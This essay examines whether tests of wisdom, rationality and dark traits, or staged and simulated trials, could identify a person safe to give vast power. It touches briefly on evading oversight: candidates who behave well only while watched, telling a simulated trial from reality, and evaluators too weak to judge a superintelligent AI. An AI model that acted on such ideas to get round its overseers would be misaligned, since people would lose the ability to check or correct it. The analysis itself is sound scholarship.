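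Consistency is the easiest aspect of moral judgement to measure. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a forum post that reviews the research, begins with the simplest sign of unreliability, where someone judges exactly the same moral claim differently on different occasions. If reflection helps, it should at least reduce the influence of order and wording. But consistency doesn't show that judgements are correct, since a person who forbids everything is also consistent. When a reader suggested telling philosophers about the order effect and letting them reconsider, Schwitzgebel answered that their opinions might stabilise without tracking the moral truth.

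A better measure would test whether people respond to the quality of an argument. Researchers could repeat the meat experiment with four essays, two for eating meat and two against it. One essay on each side would be sound, and the other would be equally well written but contain a false premise or an invalid step. Judges who disagree about meat could still agree on where the errors were. If the sound essays changed 15% of readers' minds and the flawed ones changed 14%, the soundness of the argument would have made little difference. If a course in ethics widened the gap between sound and flawed essays on both sides, it would be improving people's reasoning, not just moving them towards the teacher's opinion.

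Researchers could also plant a false belief and see how long people take to give it up. They might give volunteers a false account of how some group behaves, ask them to design rules for that group, and leave the evidence against the account where a curious person would find it. Some volunteers would spend an hour on the problem and others a month, with or without an AI to help. This would come fairly close to measuring how easily people escape entrenched false beliefs. If the people with a month were more likely to find the error, that would be some reason for optimism about much longer reflection. If they only became better at defending their rules, that would be a reason to fear what a million years of reflection might do.

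A planted falsehood can test only for mistakes that depend on facts, so it would reveal little about a sadist who already understands his victims. To count a change in his values as an improvement, the researchers would have to assume that cruelty is wrong. Almost everyone would accept that, but assuming the answer would be much less convincing on a question where decent people disagree, such as whether a painless end to all suffering would be good.

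## Psychological tests of wisdom, reasoning and character

Psychologists already have tests of wisdom, rational thinking and bad character that take less time than watching candidates for amplification reflect for a month. Together, these tests cover much of what reflective competence requires, though nobody designed them to find people who could safely be given the power to overpower the rest of the world.

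A reliable test gives consistent results, and psychologists usually express reliability as a number from 0 to 1. A test also has to be valid, meaning that it measures what its designers want to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads 70 kilograms is perfectly reliable, but it doesn't measure weight. Psychologists check validity partly by looking at how test scores correlate with other things, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

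### Wisdom as good advice

In the 1980s the psychologist Paul Baltes and his team in Berlin began asking people to think aloud about invented dilemmas. One example, from Knowable Magazine's 2026 overview *What is wisdom, and can it be taught?*, is how to counsel a 15-year-old girl who wants to get married immediately. Judges mark each answer on five criteria: knowledge of human life, knowledge of ways to handle its problems, awareness that priorities depend on circumstances, acceptance that people's values differ, and the ability to deal with uncertainty. Simply forbidding the wedding gets a low score, and asking whether the girl is seriously ill, or whether people in her community usually marry at that age, gets a higher one.

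The criteria about values and uncertainty are especially relevant to who could safely be given great power. People who expect to be wrong sometimes are less likely to get stuck in false beliefs, and those who accept other people's values are less likely to abolish them.

*How to measure wisdom* (Glück, König and colleagues, 2013) compared the Berlin test with three questionnaires. The volunteers included 47 Austrians who had been nominated as particularly wise. The correlation between two judges' marks on the Berlin test ranged from 0.47 to 0.72, depending on the criterion, and the total from all ten judges had a reliability of 0.85. The nominees averaged 3.17 out of 7, compared with 2.62 for a group of similar age. This difference was only marginally significant after the researchers allowed for the nominees' better education and vocabulary.

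Intelligence was at most weakly related to wisdom scores. Glück and colleagues found no significant correlation, while *Thirty Years of Psychological Wisdom Research*, which combined many studies, reports a correlation of 0.22 for the Berlin test. A correlation of that size means that differences in intelligence account for about 5% of the differences in wisdom scores. This is slight evidence that becoming more intelligent wouldn't automatically make a person wiser, although the studies compared ordinary people with each other and didn't raise anyone's intelligence.

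Giving good advice is also different from acting on it or caring about the person who receives it. In the Austrian study, the correlation between Berlin scores and self-reported empathy was −0.01. A confidence trickster who understands people well might give the girl excellent advice. Baltes (2004) observes in *Wisdom as Orchestration of Mind and Virtue* that people seldom agree for long about who is wise. For example, when one person suggests King Solomon, another brings up his rather ruthless methods of gaining and keeping power.

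### Reasoning about real conflicts

In the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale, by Igor Grossmann and colleagues, people recall a particular conflict from their own lives and rate how much they did things such as trying to see it from the other person's point of view or looking for a solution that worked for both sides. *Awe and Wise Reasoning* reports from the original research that the items are highly consistent with each other (above 0.90), but that people's scores two years apart correlate at only 0.48. Someone who first scored two standard deviations above average would, on average, score about one above it two years later. The scale has no significant correlation with intelligence.

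*Wise reasoning, intergroup positivity, and attitude polarization across contexts* reports that researchers have checked a measure of wise reasoning against observers' ratings of how wisely people reasoned, but this is evidence only about reasoning. Grossmann and Weststrate's recent review, *Navigating the Unknown*, connects wise reasoning with cooperation and reduced polarisation. *Wisdom in time* points out that many such claims come from studies that measured everything at about the same time. These studies can't show whether wise reasoning makes people cooperative or whether cooperative people have quarrels that are easier to reason about.

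Wisdom may not be a fixed trait, which is a more serious problem for choosing an amplified person. *Wisdom reconsidered* (2025), a year-long study of 499 adults, describes it as a set of processes that change with the context. Grossmann has found that people reason more wisely about their own troubles when they write about themselves in the third person. Tiredness and stress also affect how wisely people reason. Testing somebody during many different quarrels would give a better estimate of how they usually reason, but all of those quarrels would be with people who could walk away or fight back. Even an accurate average might therefore be a poor guide to how the person tested would treat people who could do neither.

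### Wisdom by questionnaire

The simplest way to measure wisdom is to ask people to describe themselves. The San Diego Wisdom Scale, or SD-WISE, has 24 statements, including "I treat others the way I would like to be treated", and people say how far they agree with each one. Its overall reliability was 0.72 in the original study and 0.80 in *A Self-Compassion and Mindfulness-Based Cognitive Mobile Intervention (Serene)*, a trial of a phone app. In that trial, however, the part about prosocial behaviour, which a committee would most want to rely on, had a reliability of only 0.45.

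Scores on questionnaires of this kind have little to do with intelligence, and most of the evidence for them concerns the wise person's own life. The 659 adults in *Women and Men Differ in Relative Strengths in Wisdom Profiles*, for example, also answered questions about depression, loneliness, optimism and resilience. These measures don't show whether someone would use power well, since a dictator could also be cheerful and resilient and have many friends.

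Humble people may also give themselves lower marks than fools who don't notice their own faults. Glück and colleagues report that scores on another popular questionnaire, the Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale, correlated 0.20 with self-deception and 0.24 with trying to make a good impression. In a study that Knowable Magazine describes, 165 students practised methods for becoming wiser in courses, and their scores on this scale rose by 2.5%. They may have become slightly wiser or learned which answers a wise person is supposed to give.

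The evidence that high scorers have safer values is mixed. *Wisdom and value orientations* found that people who scored high on two wisdom measures placed less importance on power, but other measures showed no such pattern. The four studies of narcissism in *Thirty Years of Psychological Wisdom Research* found almost no relationship with wisdom, though four studies are too few to rule one out.

The tests also rank people differently. In the Austrian study, the Berlin test's correlations with the three questionnaires were between 0.23 and 0.30. If two tests have a correlation of 0.25 and both sets of scores follow a normal distribution, only about 4% of the people in the top 1% on one test will be in the top 1% on the other. *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant* (Glück and Weststrate, 2022) argues that the rival theories have a lot in common and tries to combine them. That may eventually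 produce a better test, but for now the person a committee selected would depend largely on which test it used.

### Rational thinking

Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak published the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking in *The Rationality Quotient* (2016). Its 20 parts cover topics including probability, scientific reasoning, overconfidence and superstition, and it takes about three hours. A typical problem concerns a disease that one person in 1,000 has. A test always detects the disease, but it also comes back positive for 5% of healthy people. Test-takers have to estimate how likely someone who tests positive is to be ill. Many people say 95%, but the right answer is about 2%, because a group of 1,000 people will include roughly 50 healthy people with positive results and only one who is ill.

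The total score is reliable, and it correlates with intelligence at about 0.7, far more strongly than any of the wisdom tests do. There is little direct evidence that it predicts conduct, but Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Andrew Parker and Baruch Fischhoff (2007) gave a similar test to 360 adults and asked about bad outcomes in their lives, from missing a flight to spending a night in jail. People who scored higher reported fewer of them, even after the researchers allowed for differences in intelligence.

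Stanovich distinguishes the mind's processing power from what he calls the reflective mind, which sets goals and decides when a question deserves more thought. *Intelligence and Moral Development*, a 2025 review, discusses wisdom under the heading of the reflective mind. It argues that moral development requires a person to know the rules, notice what matters in a situation, imagine several responses and carry out the best one. A test of reasoning can't cover all of these abilities.

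One part of the rational thinking assessment is unusually relevant to amplification. People read short arguments about controversial issues and rate how good each one is. The testers compare these ratings with experts' ratings, after allowing for what the person already believed. Stanovich, West and Toplak (2013) found that intelligent people are about as likely as anyone else to favour arguments for their own side. If so, making somebody cleverer wouldn't remove this bias, and it would be useful to know beforehand who has it.

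The assessment is also harder to cheat than a questionnaire. A candidate could memorise the answer about the disease, but one who learned to solve every problem of that type would have become better at reasoning. However, the assessment doesn't measure the candidate's goals, so a ruler who wanted to torture his enemies forever could get full marks.

### Dark traits and the case for screening leaders

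Most tests of dark traits are also questionnaires. The Short Dark Tetrad has 28 statements, such as "Watching a fist-fight excites me", and a reliability of around 0.8 for each of the four traits. The best-known alternative is Robert Hare's Psychopathy Checklist, in which a trained examiner interviews someone, reads their records and scores them on 20 items, such as lack of remorse.

Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues (2013) analysed 48 samples and found almost no relationship between dark traits and intelligence. The evidence that these traits predict bad conduct is better than the evidence that wisdom predicts good conduct. Prisoners with high scores on Hare's checklist are moderately more likely to reoffend, and employees with more of these traits admit to more misconduct at work.

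Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue that psychological tests could matter greatly for humanity's future. They describe Hitler, Mao and Stalin as extremely narcissistic and cruel, and think people like them are probably more common among leaders than in the general population. With sufficiently advanced technology, such a leader might rule permanently. Althaus and Baumann therefore want to screen people in very influential positions, including heads of government and the first people to become whole-brain emulations.

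They anticipate the objection that historians may look harder for cruelty in leaders who did great harm and overlook it in those who did good. They accept that ideology and political instability also matter, and are only somewhat confident about the links between leaders' traits and long-term dangers. Screening for malevolence also does nothing to prevent honest mistakes like the ones behind Mao's famine.

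Existing tests may also miss the most dangerous people. Hare's checklist has one group of items about cruelty, grandiosity, manipulation and lack of guilt, and another about impulsiveness, quick anger and unrealistic goals. Althaus and Baumann worry most about people who score high on the first group and low on the second. These people stay out of prison, have no reason to see a therapist, and are clever enough to hide their traits, so researchers have mostly studied people who got caught.

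### Tests that nobody can fake

Althaus and Baumann call for measures of malevolence that people can't easily manipulate. Many people suspected Hitler of malevolence early on, but anyone who said so could be accused of slander. A test that everyone trusted would have made the suspicion common knowledge. They compare such testing to security clearances, for which candidates already accept interviews of their former spouses and neighbours.

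One option is to ask people who know the candidate. This is harder to fake than a questionnaire, but a manipulative person may have charmed their colleagues or may bribe them. Another is to scan candidates' brains while they watch others in pain, but candidates may be able to influence the result. When Harma Meffert and colleagues (2013) showed psychopathic offenders films of one hand hurting another, brain regions involved in sharing other people's feelings responded less than in ordinary people. Much of the difference disappeared when the researchers asked the offenders to try to feel what the people in the films felt, and an ambitious psychopath would know to do the same. People can also defeat brain scans meant to detect lies. In a small experiment, Giorgio Ganis and colleagues (2011) detected every liar at first, but only a third after teaching the volunteers to make tiny finger and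 toe movements at certain moments.

The Berlin wisdom test is somewhat hard to fake, because people don't know how the judges will mark their answers. Telling people to give a wise answer even made some of them do worse. But the criteria are published, and anyone hoping to receive absolute power would read them.

Governments could also misuse a trusted test to label their opponents psychopaths, much as Soviet psychiatrists diagnosed dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia". Even honest examiners can be biased towards the side that hires them. Daniel Murrie and colleagues (2013) paid more than 100 forensic experts to score the same offenders from the same files, and led some to believe that the prosecution had hired them and others that the defence had. The experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher psychopathy scores. If two rival governments each examined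 the same candidate for amplification, we should expect them to disagree for similar reasons.

Some of those who fail would also be innocent, and they might have no way to prove it. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge this, along with the worry that it is unfair to judge people by innate traits instead of by what they have done, but they still think the work is promising. Their view seems right for a head of government, since losing a chance at high office is a much smaller harm than living under a tyrant.

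Progress since 2020 has been modest, and nobody has yet produced the test that Althaus and Baumann wanted. By 2024 the EA Forum's *Risks from malevolent actors* listed several follow-up posts about what malevolence is and how to measure it. Althaus has since turned partly to ideological fanaticism, which is a matter of belief as well as character. 80,000 Hours' career profile of the problem, also titled *Risks from malevolent actors*, only "sometimes" recommends working on it, because 80,000 Hours knows of fewer promising opportunities there than in its top priority areas.

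### How many of those who pass would be safe

Suppose all 8.2 billion people alive took an extremely accurate test of whether they could safely be given vastly greater power. The test has 99% sensitivity, so 99% of safe people pass, and 99.9% specificity, so 99.9% of unsafe people fail.

If only 100 people are safe, 99 of them pass. But 0.1% of the unsafe people pass as well, and there are about 8.2 million of those. The chance that somebody who passes is safe is therefore

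99 / (99 + 8,200,000) ≈ 1 in 83,000.

If 1% of people are safe, the same test works well. About 81.2 million safe people and 8.1 million unsafe people pass, so about 91% of those who pass are safe.

| Number of safe people | Safe people who pass | Unsafe people who pass | Chance that someone who passes is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 8.2 million | 1 in 83,000 |
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 8.2 million | 1 in 830 |
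| 1 million | 990,000 | 8.2 million | 11% |
| 82 million (1%) | 81.2 million | 8.1 million | 91% |

This is the same as the disease problem, with safety in place of illness. How strongly a pass indicates that someone is safe depends on what share of people are safe, and Zhu and his critic disagreed widely about that share. Even using the critic's figure, giving vastly greater power to a random person who passed would go wrong about one time in 11.

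If we knew the test's error rates, we could settle that disagreement by counting how many people passed. About 8.2 million would pass if Zhu were right, and about 89 million if the critic were. But if the test passed 1.1% of unsafe people instead of 0.1%, roughly 90 million would pass even if Zhu were right, and we would wrongly conclude that the critic was.

Testing people repeatedly would help if the errors were independent. If 100 people were safe, about 97 of them would then pass three tests, along with only about eight unsafe people. But a person who passes one test by lying well will probably pass the next the same way. If a tenth of the 8.2 million unsafe people who passed the first test were skilled enough to pass every time, about 820,000 unsafe people would pass all three, and only about one in 8,500 of those who passed would be safe.

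A committee could also begin with a shortlist. If 10% of the people on it were safe, about 99% of those who passed the test would be safe. But drawing up a list with such a high proportion of safe people would require solving most of the original problem.

No real test of character comes near this accuracy. In 2003 the US National Research Council analyzed a hypothetical use of lie detectors to find 10 spies among 10,000 employees. On fairly generous assumptions, a test strict enough to catch eight of the spies would also flag nearly 1,600 innocent people. Even if 1% of humanity were safe and a safety test were right 90% of the time about both safe and unsafe people, only about one in 12 of those who passed would be safe.

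Screening out some dangerous people is easier than certifying that someone is safe. In the earlier example of selection for ruthlessness, 20 of the 119 people who seized power had a harmful trait. Suppose a test would have caught 80% of the people with the trait and wrongly failed 10% of the rest. Four people with the trait and 89 without it would have passed, lowering the share with the trait from 17% to about 4%. However, about 10 of the 26 people who failed would not have had the trait. A mediocre test of dark traits could therefore be well worth using on leaders, as long as nobody mistook a pass for proof that a person could be trusted with everything.

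### No outcomes to check against

To validate a test, psychologists compare its scores with what people later do. A driving examiner, for example, can check how many of those who passed went on to crash. Wisdom researchers often have to rely instead on nominations from people who may not know the nominee well. Althaus and Baumann note that training a computer to recognise malevolence in brain scans requires examples, and the available ones are mostly diagnosed psychopaths, who are not typical of those who avoid detection.

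There are no examples of amplification to check a test against. Researchers could check it against how people behave with the power they already have, but that assumes that whatever keeps a mayor honest would still work on someone nobody could stop. Even in Bendahan's experiment, a high honesty score did not protect leaders from corruption for long.

No one could establish the error rates in the table either. To be 95% confident that a test passes fewer than one in 1,000 unsafe people, researchers would have to give it to about 3,000 people they knew to be unsafe and see every one fail. The only direct way to learn that a person is unsafe with vastly greater power is to give them that power, and an irreversible catastrophe would probably end the study before researchers had identified 3,000 such people.

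## Proposed trials before amplification, and alternatives to choosing a person

A questionnaire can't show how someone behaves when nobody can stop them. Examiners would learn more by watching candidates in a similar position, preferably while the power can still be taken away. The oldest detailed plan for such a trial is about 2,400 years old.

### Plato's guardians

Plato's *Republic* (1930 translation), which contains the story of the ring, also describes how to choose the rulers, or guardians, of an imaginary city. Guardians must believe all their lives that they should do whatever is best for the city, so Socrates looks for people who won't lose that belief. He thinks people lose true beliefs against their will. He calls it theft when an argument talks them out of a belief or time makes them forget it, force when pain changes their minds, and sorcery when pleasure or fear does.

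Each has its own trial. From childhood on, examiners give the candidates tasks that make it easy to forget the belief or be misled. They also put the candidates through hard labour, pain and contests. Finally, they frighten them, much as a trainer leads a colt towards loud noises to see if it bolts, and surround them with pleasures. Anyone who passes these trials as a boy, a youth and a man may rule, and the examiners reject the others.

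Later in the dialogue, Plato adds hard study to the trials, because some people who can endure physical tests give up when they have to think. He expects few to pass, because quick learners tend to be flighty, and the steady people who are reliable in war get sleepy when they study. But he thinks one such ruler would be enough, if the city obeyed him.

In Plato's timetable, examiners select candidates at about 20 and again at 30, when they test skill in abstract argument. He worries about this stage because young people who learn to refute everything they grew up believing may end up believing nothing. He compares them to an adopted son who discovers that his parents are not his own and starts listening to flatterers instead. Those who pass study for five more years, spend 15 in junior commands and offices, still under observation, and begin to rule at 50.

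A trial like this would show whether somebody keeps to their convictions through decades of fear, temptation and boredom, which is much longer than any experiment on power has lasted. But those convictions might be wrong. Someone with false beliefs that can't be corrected would do very well, because the examiners are looking for a person nobody can talk out of a belief. Plato accepts that giving up a false belief is good, and calls it theft only when the belief was true. But the examiners can't apply that distinction unless they already know which beliefs are true.

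Plato supplements the trials with rules about how the guardians live. Socrates won't say that their education is certain to work, and he fears they may turn on the citizens like sheepdogs attacking the flock. He therefore forbids them to own gold, silver or land, or to live in houses that others can't enter. They eat together and receive a wage that just lasts the year. These rules are sensible for people who depend on the citizens for food, but someone with the power of Zhu's button could take whatever he wanted.

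### Trials with pretend power

In Plato's *Laws* (1926 translation), an unnamed Athenian imagines a drug that terrifies even the bravest man and wears off after a night's sleep. Any lawgiver would want it, because it would test courage without putting anyone in danger. No such drug exists, but wine has roughly the opposite effect. It fills people with confidence and a sense of power, so drinking with them is an inexpensive and fairly harmless way to find out how they behave when they feel that way. The Athenian points out that this is safer than testing character with something real at stake, for example by going into business with a man to find out whether he is savage, or by entrusting one's daughters, sons and wife to him to find out whether he is a slave to lust.

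A trial in a simulated world would use the same idea. The examiners would put a candidate into a convincing copy of our world and tell them that somebody had pressed the button and named them. The candidate would probably have to be a whole-brain emulation, since it would be hard to fool a person with a living body for long. The candidate would seem to gain control of everything. The examiners would watch how they used it for several simulated centuries, adding a few emergencies along the way, and then stop the simulation.

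If this worked, it would provide evidence of how a particular person acts when sure that nobody can stop them, which nothing else can provide. A candidate who became a tyrant in the simulation would harm no one, as long as the simulated people couldn't suffer. That may be hard to arrange, because simulated people convincing enough to fool the candidate might be conscious.

The candidate also has to believe the power is real. Anyone who knows such trials exist will suspect they are in one. Suppose the examiners run 999 simulated trials for every real amplification. A would-be tyrant who can't tell them apart should put the chance that he is in a trial at 99.9%. If he would lose as much by failing as he would gain from tyranny, he will behave himself in the trials, and also after a real amplification for as long as he can't tell it from a trial.

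So if he suspects he is in a trial, it is a poor test of his values but could still be a fairly good deterrent. The deterrent stops working once he can tell the trial from reality, and an amplified person might soon find a way to do so, such as carrying out a calculation too large for any computer the examiners could have built. If he got the right answer, he would know that he was not in the trial.

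### Raising a person's power in small steps

Examiners could instead give a candidate real power in stages. They would double it, wait, review what the person had done, and double it again only if they were satisfied. This would show how the person changed as their power grew, which neither the laboratory studies nor the history of dictators can do.

Zhu's factor of 10<sup>15</sup> is about 50 doublings, since 2<sup>50</sup> is about 1.13 × 10<sup>15</sup>. Suppose the person has the same chance *f* of failing disastrously at each one. Their chance of getting through all 50 is (1 − *f*)<sup>50</sup>. For this to be at least one half,

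*f* ≤ 1 − 0.5<sup>1/50</sup> ≈ 0.0138, or about 1.4%.

Even Zhu's low standard therefore requires somebody who would fail at fewer than about one doubling in 72.

To test whether a candidate is that reliable, the examiners could run independent trials at each stage. If all *n* trials at a stage succeed, the examiners can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below *f* if (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup> is at most 0.05. Showing that the rate is below about 1.4% takes 217 trials at each stage, or 10,850 altogether, and higher standards take many more.

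| Chance of passing all 50 doublings | Highest acceptable failure rate per doubling | Trials without a failure needed at each stage |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4% | 217 |
| 90% | 0.21% | 1,422 |
| 99% | 0.02% | 14,904 |

One person can't supply 217 independent trials of their own first doubling. Examiners could copy an emulation 217 times, but identical copies in identical circumstances would all do the same thing, so the examiners would learn no more from 217 copies than from one. They would have to vary the circumstances, and they would learn only about the variations they had thought of.

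The trials would also be dangerous. If the true failure rate were 1.4%, there would be a 95% chance that at least one of the 217 copies failed, which is why a perfect record would be convincing evidence of a lower rate. A failure at the first doubling would be bad behaviour by somebody only twice as powerful as their neighbours, but a failure at the 45th might well be the catastrophe that the examiners were trying to prevent.

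At some point, then, the examiners lose the ability to stop the trial. If people's power could simply be added together, someone who had been through 33 doublings would have as much power as about 8.6 billion ordinary people, more than everyone alive. Seventeen doublings would remain, and the person would submit to the remaining checks only if they chose to. In practice the examiners would lose control sooner, since eight billion people never all act together.

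A clean record up to that point would still be some evidence that a person is safe. Suppose the examiners initially considered every failure rate equally plausible, then watched one person pass 33 doublings. If the failure rate stays the same, so that the last 17 doublings are no harder than the first 33, the chance that this person passes all 17 is 34/51, or two in three. Zhu would accept those odds, but most people with something to lose would not.

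### Removing the temptations

In Dai's 2018 proposal, a group of emulated humans controls an advanced AI, whose ultimate goal is whatever they would settle on after enough reflection. Their surroundings would be safe and familiar, with very little temptation to resist. Running the emulations for that long would at first take too much computing power, so the designers give the AI a hint that it can start by learning from actual humans. If the actual humans later become corrupted, the AI may by then be powerful enough to stop relying on them and work out the emulations' conclusions directly.

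This would show what people think when nobody is threatening, flattering or rushing them. Some of Dai's readers doubted that those views would be the right thing to act on. Slepnev pointed out that the emulated people might realise they were probably in a simulation and behave differently. Dai noted that selfish people might look after their emulated selves instead of the originals.

Another researcher said he would often trust people who were in a situation over idealised people reasoning about it from far away. The reply was that the emulated people could choose to have any experience they thought they needed, once they were ready for it. That answers most of the objection, but some informative experiences are so horrible that it would be sensible to decline them. Being waterboarded, for example, might help someone judge whether torture is ever justified.

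The proposal also depends heavily on whoever designs the surroundings. A tenth-century monk would find a monastery safe, familiar and supportive, and after a thousand years there he would probably still be a monk. The designers could give him more varied company, but they would then be choosing which influences were good for him, and his conclusions might reflect their opinions as much as his own.

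### Being competent enough to wait

Under Zhu's lower standard, a person need only be competent enough to improve their own competence first. In the version he describes, they would work out exactly what competence is, create a successor guaranteed to have it, and leave the important decisions to that successor. This standard suggests a simpler trial, in which examiners could ask candidates how they would spend the first day, then check in a simulation whether they kept to the plan.

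Zhu's own objection is that emergencies would interrupt the trials. In his example, a powerful AI looks like the only way out of a crisis, so the person builds one, finds it too weak, makes it stronger, and realises too late that this was a mistake.

How serious this is depends on what the button does. Someone whose thinking had sped up enough would have a long time to consider each second of the crisis, so it would hardly interrupt them, but someone with immense resources and an ordinary mind would have to respond with whatever judgement they had on the first day. Examiners who could choose the order should therefore provide speed and intelligence first and resources last, although this brings back the problem of solitude.

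The plan also lets the person decide what counts as becoming more competent, so a religious leader might spend the whole period in prayer and sincerely report that it had gone very well.

### Why a good performance might mislead

A candidate may behave well only while being tested. In a popular but probably untrue story, Cardinal Felice Peretti hobbled on crutches and seemed close to death until the other cardinals elected him pope in 1585, then threw the crutches away. The same strategy would work against most of these trials. Plato's candidates would have to keep up the act until they were 50, which would defeat many impostors. It might not defeat someone who expected to rule for a billion years, because a century of good behaviour would be only a ten-millionth of that time.

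Some candidates would be sincere. They might be generous because other people's good opinion matters to them, and not know what they would be like if it stopped mattering.

Success at one scale also may not carry over to the next. After 20 doublings in a staged trial, Zhu's religious leader is about a million times as powerful as an ordinary person, but he still has to trade and negotiate with unbelievers, and he may have become quite fond of them. After 34, he doesn't need them for anything. He could pass every check honestly up to that point and then decide that it would be cruel not to save their souls. Plato similarly wrote in old age that even a man who fully understood the public good would put his own interests first once he ruled without having to answer to anyone. If Plato is right, a person's record while accountable is a poor guide to how they will behave once that accountability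 ends.

Finally, the examiners need a good deal of the competence they are looking for. Plato warns that a city that can't tell true virtue from its imitations will appoint the wrong rulers without realising it. During a staged trial, the gap in ability between the examiners and the candidate would also widen. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, a forum post from June 2026, argues that a superintelligent AI is hard to align because the people evaluating it are much less capable than it is. They can't understand its inner workings, and it has many ways to gain power that they wouldn't think of. People examining a vastly cleverer human would have much the same trouble.

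Suppose that after 25 doublings a candidate wants to close every school in the world. The idea might be brilliant or disastrous, and the examiners may be unable to follow the explanation. If they fail everybody whose conclusions they dislike, they will select people who share their own mistakes, just as slaveholders running the trial in 1600 would have failed abolitionists.

One remedy is to have the copy at each stage examine the copy at the next. A copy that had passed 24 doublings could examine one that had just passed its 25th, so the examiner would always be at least half as powerful as the copy it examined. Christiano has worked on similar arrangements for AI, in which people use each system to help them supervise a stronger one. This closes much of the gap in ability, but a mistake both copies share could go through all 50 stages without anyone noticing.

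The examiners could also judge only the candidate's method, not whether the conclusions were correct. It is much easier to check whether the candidate asked for other opinions, tried the idea in one town first, and left a way to reverse it. A candidate who wanted to close all the schools at once would fail, however good the reasons. This test would reject some people who were right, but it would catch many of the hasty ones, and even fairly ordinary examiners could use it.

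### Actual plans to make people more intelligent

Nobody is close to building Zhu's button, but some people hope to make humans considerably more intelligent. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who has also worked on the mathematics of AI safety, surveyed possible methods in 2024, including editing genes in adult brains, connecting brains to computers or to each other, and selecting or editing the genomes of embryos. In 2025 he wrote about how greater human intelligence might reduce or increase the danger from advanced AI. More intelligent people might work out how to make AI safe, or see more easily why nobody should build advanced AI yet, but they might also build it sooner.

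Most estimated gains from embryo selection are modest. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom calculated in 2014 that choosing the most promising of ten embryos might add about 11 or 12 IQ points, if genetic predictions became good enough. Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the predictions then available would add about 2.5. Repeated rounds of selection, using eggs and sperm grown in a laboratory, could in theory add much more.

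IQ scores show how people rank against each other, so no number of points amounts to a doubling. But the imagined 50 doublings are clearly far out of reach. A thousand people as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann might transform science, but the rest of the world could still easily overpower them. Brain emulation would go further, at least in speed. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while computer chips switch a few billion times, so an emulation that made full use of this difference would think roughly ten million times faster than we do, which is still only about 23 doublings.

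None of these methods does much to improve values directly. Selecting embryos for intelligence should leave cruelty about as common as it is now, since dark traits have almost nothing to do with intelligence. Parents might be able to select for kindness as well, but genetic predictions of personality are even weaker than those of intelligence. The main safeguard is that the children would grow up slowly, among parents, friends and rivals who could object to what they did. There would also be many of them, so no one person would be far ahead of the rest.

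People who prefer human enhancement to AI often reason that humans already have decent values and only need to be smarter, whereas an AI would have to be given decent values. One commenter objected that if human values would survive an enormous increase in intelligence, then keeping an AI's values intact as it improves should also be easier than these people think. This is a fair point about enormous increases, but it is much weaker against an extra 30 IQ points, because many people are already that far above average and don't seem to be less moral than anyone else.

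### Writing down what good reasoning is

Researchers could try to define competence exactly and then build an AI that has it, instead of looking for a competent person. Zhu understands agent foundations this way, and his example is logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and three colleagues introduced in 2016.

Garrabrant and colleagues asked how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements that it hasn't yet proved or disproved. For example, before anyone has calculated a very distant digit of pi, it seems sensible to think it has a 10% chance of being a 7. They treated these probabilities as prices in a market, where a share in a statement eventually pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner that thinks a statement is 10% likely will buy or sell shares in it for 10 cents. The reasoner meets their criterion if no trader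 with a reasonably quick method of choosing trades can make unlimited profits by trading with it while risking only a limited amount of money.

Some trader could profit from any pattern in the reasoner's mistakes. If the reasoner kept assigning a 10% probability to a type of statement that was true half the time, a trader could grow rich by repeatedly buying shares in those statements. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can meet the criterion. They also proved that any reasoner that meets it will have consistent beliefs in the long run and will learn to recognise many patterns long before it can prove them.

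This is an impressive result about ideal reasoning, but it does not come close to defining reflective competence. The guarantees apply only in the long run, and the reasoner might hold badly mistaken beliefs for a billion years first. The program is also far too slow to use. The market works because proofs eventually settle the bets, but nobody knows what would settle a bet on whether it is wrong to replace humanity with happier beings, so a trader who was right about it might never profit.

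There may be no correct definition to find. A commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* thought that people might just be making philosophy up from their prior beliefs and surroundings, with no right way to do it, much as there are no right preferences. If so, a formal definition would describe only its writers' taste in reasoning, and an AI that followed it perfectly could impose that taste on everyone. In the post, Dai, who has been interested in the question for years, wrote in 2023 that he wasn't making much progress and that almost nobody else was working on it. He described one person who was confident of having a solution but too busy to publish it.

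### Letting everyone think first

Toby Ord proposed in *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity should first make itself safe from extinction and other permanent disasters, and then spend as long as it needs deciding what kind of future would be best. He and William MacAskill call this the long reflection. People would do the reflecting themselves, whereas coherent extrapolated volition would have an AI predict where it would lead. The process might take centuries, but most people would carry on with their lives, and only irreversible decisions, such as how to settle other galaxies, would have to wait.

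A major advantage of the long reflection is that nobody has to pick the right person. It would also preserve the disagreement that Zhu credits with keeping humanity from getting permanently stuck in bad situations, and give unpopular arguments time to gain acceptance.

The main objection to a long reflection is that somebody would have to enforce it. If one country or company could settle the galaxy while the others were still debating, the debate would be pointless. The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2021 that preventing this would take a world government strong enough to hold everyone back for a very long time, and that such a government might never allow the reflection to end. Its leaders would have close to the power that makes Zhu's button frightening, and choosing them would raise the problem that the long reflection was supposed to avoid. MacAskill accepts much of this. In *What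 We Owe the Future* (2022), he says a long reflection seems unlikely to happen, but he recommends getting as close to it as we can by keeping options open and letting different societies try different ways of living.

More time might also help less than Ord hopes. The commenter who doubted that philosophy has a right method also thought that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning unless they regularly check them against reality. A civilisation that put off all its largest decisions would have few chances to check its reasoning on the questions it most wanted to answer. MacAskill's more experimental version does better because people could see how the different societies turned out.

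### Dividing the power

In old age, Plato came to recommend divided power. He thought no young person could hold supreme authority without being ruined by it, and he praised Sparta for splitting its government between two kings, a council of elders and a board of annual magistrates.

Whether dividing power makes people safer depends on whether each person gains the ability to act alone or to block the others. Suppose five people share control of something irreversible, such as releasing an engineered organism to wipe out malaria. Each has an independent 10% chance of misjudging whether to do it.

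| Who must agree to release it | Chance they release it when they shouldn't | Chance they fail to release it when they should |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 41% | 0.001% |
| Any three | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

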